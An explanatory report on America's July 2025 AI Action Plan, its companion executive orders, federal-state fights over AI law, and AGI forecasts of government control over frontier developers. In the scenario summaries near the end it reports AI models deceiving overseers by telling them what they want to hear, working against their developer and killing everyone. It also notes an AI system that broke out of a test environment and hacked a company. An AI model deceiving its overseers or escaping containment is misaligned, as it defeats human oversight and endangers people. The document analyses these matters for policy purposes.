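# What America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 Asked of Frontier AI Developers

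## The plan, its three companion orders and what they could require

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a statement of federal policy on artificial intelligence, on 23 July 2025. On the same day, President Donald Trump signed three executive orders that turn parts of the plan into instructions. They cover permits for data centres, exports of American AI and the language models that federal agencies buy. The 28-page plan contains more than 90 recommendations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). All of them are addressed to the federal government. A small share concern the companies that build the most capable AI models, and these can affect those companies only through what an agency may propose to them, buy from them or help them pay for.

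Such companies are known as frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are the usual American examples. The White House used the word "frontier" throughout the plan without defining it or setting a threshold of computing power or ability above which a model would count.

A developer's most valuable possession is the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

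The federal office that deals most directly with frontier developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, the Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, the month before the plan appeared. Lutnick gave it six tasks, including testing models for risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, and making voluntary agreements with AI companies.

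By October 2026 the office had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (CAISI here refers to the office under all its names.) By then Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

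### Origin and structure

Trump commissioned the plan on 23 January 2025 through Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave three presidential advisers 180 days to submit an action plan for sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". It also started a review of everything agencies had done under the Biden administration's main AI order. The deadline for the plan was 22 July, and the White House published it the next day.

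The same three advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Kratsios also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP led the drafting and had more than 10,000 public comments to draw on, according to the House Science Committee. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, as the primary staff drafter.

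The plan has three "pillars", which the White House also sets out on a web page, *America's AI Action Plan*. The first, on innovation, has fifteen headings that range from deregulation to fake evidence in court. The second, on infrastructure, has eight, covering data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third has seven on diplomacy and security abroad, though they include the testing of American models. Each heading has a few paragraphs on the problem and then a list of "Recommended Policy Actions", most of which name the agency that should lead. The items are short, and protecting AI companies against theft, for instance, takes up one bullet point. No item has a completion deadline or a sum of money attached.

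The plan, its three companion orders and Executive Order 14179 do not use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (usually, AI that matches people across the range of intellectual work) or "superintelligence" (AI well beyond that). The plan comes closest in its section on secure data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies, which refers to "the vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future". Elsewhere it acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood, and warns that the most powerful ones may soon pose new national security risks. Fifteen months after the plan, the name of the government's testing office included the phrase "Super Intelligence".

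### What each kind of document can oblige a company to do

The action plan has the least legal force of these documents. Latham & Watkins advised clients that it is not formally binding and does not require federal agencies, let alone companies, to take specific actions. In the press release that the White House (2025) issued at the launch, Rubio said the plan's goals "set expectations for the Federal Government". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, also classes the document as applying mainly to government. The plan can bind agencies only politically, because agency heads work for the president and have strong reason to carry out what the president has approved. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, concluded that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders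 and on what the agencies did.

An executive order is a written directive from the president that can have the force of law. It must rest either on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders*, an introduction by Richards (2021) for the Congressional Research Service. An order that created a duty or a penalty without either basis would amount to legislation, which is Congress's job (American Constitution Society, 2025). An order with a valid basis can still severely affect private people; Richards's examples include the one that led to the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. But most orders govern officials, and they usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a 1957 report by the House Government Operations Committee. Another Congressional Research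 Service paper, also titled *Executive Orders*, quotes this as a widely accepted description.

The three companion orders are of this ordinary sort. They instruct agency heads and other officials, and in none of them did Trump invoke a power to direct what AI companies build or release. In the purchasing order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump declared that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". Under a standard clause at the end of each order, nobody gains a right to enforce it in court against the United States. A developer that was refused federal land for a data centre, for example, could not sue under the order alone. It would have to challenge the agency's own action, and courts sometimes set such actions aside when they conflict with a statute.

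Executive orders are also easy to undo, because the president who signed them or a later one can generally revoke or change them. For example, Trump used section 4 of the data centre order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), to revoke an order on AI infrastructure that President Biden had signed six months earlier. A company planning a plant that will take years to build and decades to pay off therefore can't rely on such an order staying in force.

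An agency memorandum ranks below an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, uses memoranda to guide other agencies on how to manage themselves, including how to buy things. Such a memorandum can change what a company must do, but it works through a contract. The purchasing order gave OMB 120 days to issue guidance on two principles for language models, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies then had to require compliance with those principles in new contracts for language models, and in existing contracts where practicable. Neither the order nor the guidance places obligations on a developer with no federal customers. If a developer under contract breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for the cost of taking the model out of service.

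Regulations, by contrast, can bind companies directly. An agency can write them where Congress has given it the power, often after publishing a draft and taking comments. The plan proposes a few, including new Commerce Department export controls on components of chipmaking machines, which would bind the firms that make those components. It proposes no comparable rules on what a frontier developer may train or release. What an agency can regulate also depends on the underlying statute. The plan recommends that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work, but Bullock doubted that a power over telecommunications services could support any broad override of those laws.

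A general duty on every frontier developer, whether or not it sells to the government, would ordinarily need a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* says Congress could enact transparency and accountability requirements, among other things. The plan did not call for such a law. States can still pass their own, as Latham & Watkins noted, although the plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI-related funding.

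CAISI also lacked a basis in statute, so a year after the plan gave it a leading part in testing frontier models, its existence still depended on executive branch decisions. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the office into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

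### The provisions that reach frontier developers

The table lists the seven subjects in the plan that concern frontier developers, with the plan's printed page numbers. An "invitation" is an agency's request for cooperation, which the developer may decline. A "condition" is a requirement the developer must meet if it wants a particular sale or benefit. An "offer" is help the developer may accept or refuse.

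| Subject | Page | Lead agency | What the developer faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 22 | CAISI, with agencies expert in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons | Invitation to have its models evaluated for national security risks |
| Theft and attack | 12; related items on 16 and 18–19 | Defense Department, Homeland Security and CAISI | Offer of help with protection; invitation to work on security standards |
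| Biosecurity | 23 | OSTP for sharing data on suspicious customers; CAISI for model evaluations; none for the screening rule | Invitation to have its models tested; the one condition falls on research institutions with federal funding |
| Open weights | 4–5 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (Commerce) for wider use; NIST, OSTP and the National Science Foundation for access to computing | Offer of a "supportive environment"; the choice to publish weights stays with the developer |
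| Purchasing rules | 4 | None in the plan; OMB under the companion order | Condition on sales of language models to federal agencies |
| Data centres | 14–15 | None in the plan; mainly Commerce, Interior, Energy, Defense and the Environmental Protection Agency under the companion order | Offer of finance, faster permits and federal land, with limits on foreign adversaries' technology |
| Exports | 20 | Commerce Department | Offer of federal backing for sales abroad, on condition that the deal meets American security requirements |

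The wording of the recommended actions supports this sorting. Agencies are to evaluate models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" against theft. Only two recommended actions in the plan open with the word "require", and both apply to people or institutions that receive federal research money. One concerns the disclosure of datasets. The other, the biosecurity rule, would make institutions with this funding use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

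Of the seven subjects, purchasing comes closest to a demand about how a model behaves. It was also among the quickest to gain legal force, because the companion order followed on the same day. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explicitly links the order to this part of the plan. This helps explain why Latham & Watkins could write that the plan places no direct requirements on companies and also predict substantive new obligations for AI developers once agencies carry it out. The firm expected those obligations to fall above all on government contractors.

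The export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models, software and services for foreign markets. The Commerce Department chooses which packages get priority access to federal loans, guarantees and other support. Companies that don't apply have no duties under the programme, though they remain subject to ordinary export controls.

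In an eighth item, on page 12, the White House recommended that the Defense Department seek agreements with cloud providers and operators of computing infrastructure to give the military priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This could affect some frontier developers, because they or their parent companies run large data centres. Here too, a company would have no obligation until it signed an agreement.

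This sorting is by legal form, which may understate the pressure on a company. The Commerce Department houses CAISI, runs the export programme and leads the search for data centre finance. A developer that declines an invitation to have its models tested may want something else from the same department a month later. Neither the plan nor the orders make any of that help conditional on taking part in testing.

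## The administration's case: private companies lead and government clears the way

The officials behind the plan asked little of frontier developers because they believed the United States was in a race with China that private companies would win or lose, and that the government could help most by removing obstacles. This view had shaped policy since Trump's first day back in office, and in December 2025 it led to an open conflict with the states.

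### The argument

In the plan's introduction, the White House compared the competition over AI to the space race. It argued that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's technical standards and gain most of the economic and military benefits. On this view, because companies do the inventing, regulation that delays them also holds back the country. Michael Kratsios applied the same reasoning at the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

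In a February 2025 speech in Paris, which the plan quotes, Vice President JD Vance also argued that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents. Complying with rules has fixed costs, such as lawyers and auditors, which a large company can spread over much more revenue than a start-up can. Vance said that when a huge company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would help. David Sacks made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025, accusing it of using fear to capture its regulators, which Anthropic denied.

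Sacks also thought the danger had been overstated. In an August 2025 post, he argued that the leading models were close in ability and that no company was pulling far ahead with a model that improved itself. On this view, competition already checks each developer, and early rules would guard against something that isn't happening. This part of the case depends most on the pace of progress, and it would weaken if AI began to speed up its own development or if one company gained a long lead.

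Finally, the White House argued that slow adoption was the bottleneck in using AI, especially in large, established organisations, and gave health care as an example. It proposed "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI tools under a regulator's supervision and share the results. The causes it listed for slow adoption included complex regulation, but also distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The last two are reasons for more government work, and the plan assigned NIST to help develop national standards for AI in fields such as health care and energy.

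Dean Ball, who drafted much of the plan, has defended a more qualified version of this position. After leaving the White House in August 2025, he proposed a federal law that would suspend some kinds of state AI regulation for a few years and require the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

### What the companies asked for

Many of the developers' requests to the White House in March 2025 favored the same approach. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with a single federal office on national security and get relief from state laws in return. Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models, and argued that developers shouldn't be responsible for misuse by customers they can't observe. Meta focused on open-weight models, which it presented as America's best way to compete with China. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs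 many AI start-ups, wanted regulators to police harmful uses of AI rather than model development, and thought any rules on development should come from the federal government.

These companies also wanted protection for training on copyrighted material. The plan does not mention copyright, although Trump said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. The plan also gave them less than they had asked for on state laws, since it only proposed considering a state's rules when awarding federal money.

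The submissions don't fit well with Vance's argument about incumbents. Google, Meta and OpenAI, among the largest companies in the field, were asking for fewer rules, which suggests that in 2025 the biggest firms mostly expected to gain from deregulation. The point about fixed costs is still sound for a rule that applies to every company regardless of size.

### What the repeal of Biden's order removed

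Before January 2025, the federal government had one tool specifically for frontier developers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, instructed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, six months before the plan.

| | Under Executive Order 14110 | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|
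| Who had to report | Companies training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences); owners of very large computing clusters | Nobody |
| Content | Training plans; security of the training process; who held the weights and how they protected them; results of safety tests | Whatever a company agreed to share |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence | Voluntary agreements with CAISI |
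| How far it got | Commerce demanded information from developers in early 2024 and proposed a rule on quarterly reports that September, but never made it final | OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in August 2024 |

Even in its full form, this requirement only made companies tell the government about large training runs and hand over their test results. They didn't need permission to train or release a model. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey companies about the industrial base for national defence. Critics thought that a standing system of reports on AI safety stretched that power too far, and a court never settled the question.

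The repeal can't have done much for small companies, because few developers would have reached the reporting threshold. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that no more than fifteen companies would have to report. A start-up building products on someone else's model would not have had to. The repeal did end the government's right to information about the largest training runs and how well developers protected the resulting models. The plan's testing proposals offered a voluntary way to regain some of that information.

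### Rules, cases, grants and telecoms

The first section of the plan, "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", contains five recommended actions. Two of them concern existing federal rules. The White House science office was to ask businesses and the public which regulations hold AI back, and the president's budget office was to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The science office issued its request in September 2025. It was particularly interested in rules that assume a person does the work, in fields such as medicine and transport. Three months later Trump said his administration had already updated federal rules to remove barriers to AI, but he did not name one. There was little left to repeal for frontier developers, because no federal regulation governed the training or release of a model.

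The third action was a review of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The White House wanted the commission to check investigations begun under Biden for legal theories that unduly burden AI, and to seek changes to past orders where appropriate. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The law firm Mintz (2026) linked that decision to the plan. Rytr is not a frontier developer, but the legal theory behind the case could have applied to one. The FTC had treated Rytr as responsible for supplying a tool that customers might use to deceive people, and any general-purpose chatbot could be used that way. The FTC has still scrutinized large companies. In September 2025 it ordered Google's parent company, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others to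 hand over information on how their chatbots affect children.

The fourth action, on grants to states, was fairly restrained. Agencies were to limit a state's funding only if its AI rules might make the funding less effective. The White House added that the federal government should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

The fifth action was the review of state AI laws by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Bullock doubted that the review could lead to a broad override of those laws. According to Mintz, FCC commissioner Olivia Trusty warned in February 2026 about fragmented state regulation of AI.

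### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Congress could override state AI laws by statute, but it had repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Republican leaders were circulating similar language in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

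Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It went well beyond the plan. Trump now wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws, and ordered his officials to act against the most onerous ones until Congress passed it. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so this one works through several agencies:

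- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, and to declare the states on it ineligible for certain broadband funds.
- The FCC was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
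- The FTC was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress. The bill had to leave room for state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

The exemptions in the last item apply only to the proposed bill. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) pointed out that they don't limit the task force, which could use any legal argument the attorney general thought fit. One argument in the order is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce outside the state. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the farms were in other states.

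The broadband money was the largest lever, but a year later the administration had barely used it. Congress created the $42 billion programme in 2021, and up to $21 billion remained for purposes other than building networks. Commerce was due to publish its conditions in March 2026, but it missed that date and several later estimates for guidance on the money, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). By the end of September, senators from both parties were pressing for the guidance. The delay held up money for every state, whether or not it had regulated AI.

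The only state law Trump named in the order was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that could lead to decisions against people in protected groups. The law mainly concerned systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it affected frontier developers less than the firms using their models. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the administration singled out the Colorado law again in a July 2026 proposal against state AI laws, although the state had already repealed it. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal but can't fully explain it, because Colorado's legislators had postponed the law in August 2025, before Trump signed the order.

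The Justice Department has backed a frontier developer in court. xAI sued to stop a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. By August 2026, the department had filed in support of xAI and a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the law, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). A win would spare xAI a restriction on one feature of its products, but it would not settle whether a state may require safety plans or incident reports from frontier developers, as California and New York do.

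Six months after the order, states in general were still increasing their regulation of AI, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Justice Department also widened its own priorities, creating another task force in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

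### The bills in Congress

By the summer of 2026, the members of Congress working to override state AI laws were also proposing new duties for developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

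In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements: risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, ahead of the full text.

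Senate negotiators considered going further. Their draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, attributed these terms to aides and others close to the talks whom Reuters interviewed. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and by late September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote on amendments would have to wait until after the November election, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Democrats won that election, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January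 2027 will lapse.

### What changed for a frontier developer

The repeal of Executive Order 14110, which came before the plan, had the clearest direct effect. But it is unlikely to have sped up American AI by much, because the quarterly reports it ended were a minor expense for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. In the December order, Trump credited his policies with trillions of dollars of investment. But demand for AI was growing fast anyway, and nobody knows how much companies would have invested under Biden's rules.

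Supporters of the plan have a better reply, which is that companies avoided rules that would otherwise have followed. The White House described Biden's order as the forerunner of an onerous regime, and a later administration could have lowered the reporting threshold or turned reports into licences. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and it applies only to federal rules. Companies had asked above all for relief from state rules, and Congress had not passed it by late November 2026. The leading proposals would grant that relief only along with audits, incident reports or a federal power to block a release, all of which go further than the reporting duty that Trump repealed.

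## The scenario writers' case: government takes control as AI nears human level

Some forecasters expected a hands-off policy like the plan's to be temporary. They wrote AGI scenarios, which are detailed forecasts of how AI reaches and passes human-level ability, usually in the late 2020s. In the two best-known scenarios, both published before the plan, the federal government starts on friendly terms with the companies and by 2027 or 2028 controls, or at least shares control of, the leading developer. Vice President Vance had read one of them, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

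### A government project by 2027 or 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought it was the only sane option.

He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, as AI agents began to automate software engineering and other office work. Officials would start to ask whether the country needed another Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would put trillions of dollars into chips and electric power.

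Aschenbrenner thought government control might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than literal nationalisation, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud providers, AI developers and the government. The developers would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He pointed out that this would still be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies would be free to pursue civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

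### The month-by-month version

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave a much more exact sequence of events. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, also used to work at OpenAI and runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and his colleagues described much of the scenario as guesswork and said they were substantially less certain about the period after 2026, when the government makes most of its moves.

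In late 2026 the Defense Department starts contracting directly with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. The company keeps its next model, Agent-2, to itself, and in February 2027 it briefs the White House, the Defense Department and CAISI (under its old name), partly because only the executive branch could stop it in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues also listed favours the White House could do for the company, including cutting red tape, helping with security and overriding state laws. Three months after they published, the Action Plan offered the first two and a cautious version of the third.

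Officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. The model is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. A staffer drafts a memo with options up to full nationalisation. The president's advisers, all tech industry leaders, talk him out of nationalising, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. Chinese spies then steal Agent-2's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

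From May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and employees who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. By August AI systems do most of the company's research, and defence officials worry that a country six months behind in AI could be defenceless. They order OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections and wiretap its employees.

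In October a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that the company's newest model is working against it. The government responds by expanding its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, who manage the project together. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

The scenario has two endings, depending on how the committee votes. In one, the committee votes six to four to keep using the suspect model. Officials keep their seats, but the AI learns to tell them what they want to hear, and it eventually kills everyone. In the other, the project slows down, and in November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20%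 to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "soft nationalization".

### Why cooperation would turn into command

Both forecasts share the plan's premise that the United States is in a race with China and has to win it. They differ from the plan on whether private companies can be trusted with the technology once it matters to the military.

The change begins with a shock, because officials find it hard to act on a trend. Aschenbrenner compared this to Covid in the spring of 2020, when New York's mayor was still telling people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. For AI, he thought the shock might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading developers.

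Officials then conclude that the companies can't protect what they have built. In 2024, Aschenbrenner warned that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He doubted that any private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's security in early 2026 is typical of a fast-growing tech company and can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers.

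Protecting a company from spies quickly leads to controls on its staff. Model weights are a huge file, so limiting the connections out of a data centre makes them much harder to steal. But many of a developer's research ideas are simple enough to pass on in conversation. In the scenario, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from rival companies, which leads to security clearances and wiretaps.

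Finally, Aschenbrenner argued that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He wrote that courts, elections and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He thought ordinary regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly. But in a fast race, he argued, somebody would have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months, while weighing ambiguous safety data and reports of a Chinese theft. He compared this to fighting a war.

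The two forecasts differ on Congress's role. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress involved to provide money and act as a check, and suggested the Senate confirm the project's key officials. In *AI 2027*, Congress and the courts are too slow, divided and poorly informed to matter much.

| Instrument | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | Joint venture or similar, between late 2026 and 2028 | Late 2026, then expanded in steps |
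| Compelled security | Secure site for researchers; government protection of data centres | New contract terms and government security staff, February 2027; fewer internet connections, August 2027 |
| Vetting and surveillance of staff | "Extreme vetting", constant monitoring, less freedom to leave | Clearances, May 2027; wiretaps, August 2027 |
| Limits on release | Military uses reserved for government; civilian products later | Mostly the company's own choice |
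| Emergency powers over computing | Congress pays for chips and power | Defense Production Act: contingency plan in August 2027, used that November in the slowdown ending |
| Role in management | Government chain of command | Oversight Committee, October 2027 |
| Merger of companies | "Voluntary", by 2028 | November 2027, in the slowdown ending |

The forecasts are least useful on limits on release. In July 2027 OpenBrain gives outside evaluators a week with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model. One evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can then guide amateurs through designing one. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, relying on its safeguards and on keeping the weights secure, and no agency steps in. Britain's testing institute doesn't see the better models, because OpenBrain promised only to share models before deployment and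 counts only external release as deployment.

### Papers that separate security from takeover

Aschenbrenner's idea had some official support. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites that recommendation but treats a single project under direct government control as the extreme end of a range. It discusses how to make such a project safe if it happens, and suggests that the Defense Production Act might provide the authority for it.

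*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports an investigation that found severe security weaknesses at frontier developers and in their supply chains. American data centres, for example, rely on key components made in China. The paper says these problems need fixing "whether or not we launch a national project". A government could impose strict security rules on several companies and leave them independent, which weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that the need for security was almost enough on its own to justify a government project.

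In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US government stays passive for much longer. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, so its government makes good choices, but even this government does little at first. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 and some other small reforms while the companies keep racing. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner negotiates a deal with China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

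In *AI 2040*, the two governments control AI through computing hardware, as Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They license sales of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. They also agree on a limit to how capable new models may be, and raise it together. Existing companies continue to train and sell models under these rules.

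### What the forecasters changed

Kokotajlo has changed his forecasts several times. His median date for AGI was 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027* and 2028 by the time he published it. It moved to 2030 late in 2025 and then became earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) also forecast when a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the same work. He moved his median for that point from late 2029 to mid 2028, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than he expected. Rodriguez and Cox report that by August 2026 he expected full automation of AI research by the end of 2028.

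He also estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, counting from April 2025, the February 2027 theft would fall in early 2028 and the Oversight Committee in early 2029. These dates assume that officials react to AI's abilities at the same rate as in the story, which is a separate guess from how fast the abilities arrive.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who had worked on the original timelines and had expected slower progress than the main authors did, partly because of government intervention. After a year that included a bitter dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the update moved its forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031 and raised the odds that later parts of the story would happen.

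Kokotajlo's views on what government should do have shifted too. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he said he may have been wrong to have almost nothing important happen in *AI 2040* before the deal with China. He now thought serious domestic rules were easier to pass than a treaty and would make a treaty more likely. After an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, he lowered his estimate of the chance that Washington would simply race ahead from 30% to 20%, and raised his estimate of the chance of something like his recommended deal from 15% to 18%.

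He now also presents nationalisation as a danger. He told Lawfare that if all the leading companies are in one country, its government could take them over and leave one man in charge of all the AIs. He wants frontier developers spread over several countries, with their research published, partly because a regulator may have few staff, lack expertise or fall under the industry's influence. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* already contained this worry. In it, a small group of executives and officials ends up with power over everyone else, which the scenario's summary calls a "committee takeover".

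The July 2025 plan seems to address a different problem from the one in these forecasts. Faster, Please!'s *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (2025) described it as a competitiveness policy, not a blueprint for a world with superintelligence. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* was fairly positive, but quoted a critic who called the plan a missed opportunity to discuss losing control of AI. The closest thing to an official answer was David Sacks's post two weeks later on how closely matched the leading models were.

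### Objections

The scenarios depend on AI becoming very capable very soon. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. That objection is now somewhat weaker. In a scorecard in *How did Leopold do?*, a commenter judges Aschenbrenner right about the growth of AI's abilities, computing and investment, but wrong in predicting that open-weight models would fade. The commenter leaves AGI by 2027 and the government project as open questions.

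Sacks's point about competition is especially damaging to *AI 2027*. The plot needs one company to be far enough ahead that officials know which one to brief and guard, and eventually which one should get everyone else's chips. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complains that it is hard to read OpenBrain as anything but OpenAI. If three or four developers are level, a president who wants to consolidate them has to pick a winner, and the losers have good reason to fight the decision. Contract terms and clearances avoid this problem because the government can apply them to each company.

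Another objection is that the state may not be competent enough. Aschenbrenner raised it against his own argument, predicting that the government would be late and clumsy. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in a 1939 letter, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding. The full-scale bomb project began in December 1941, more than two years after the letter. In *AI 2027*, about one year passes between the government's first direct contract with OpenBrain and the merger of the companies. Aschenbrenner called the state's competence perhaps the most important unknown and offered no real answer beyond saying that start-ups would do worse.

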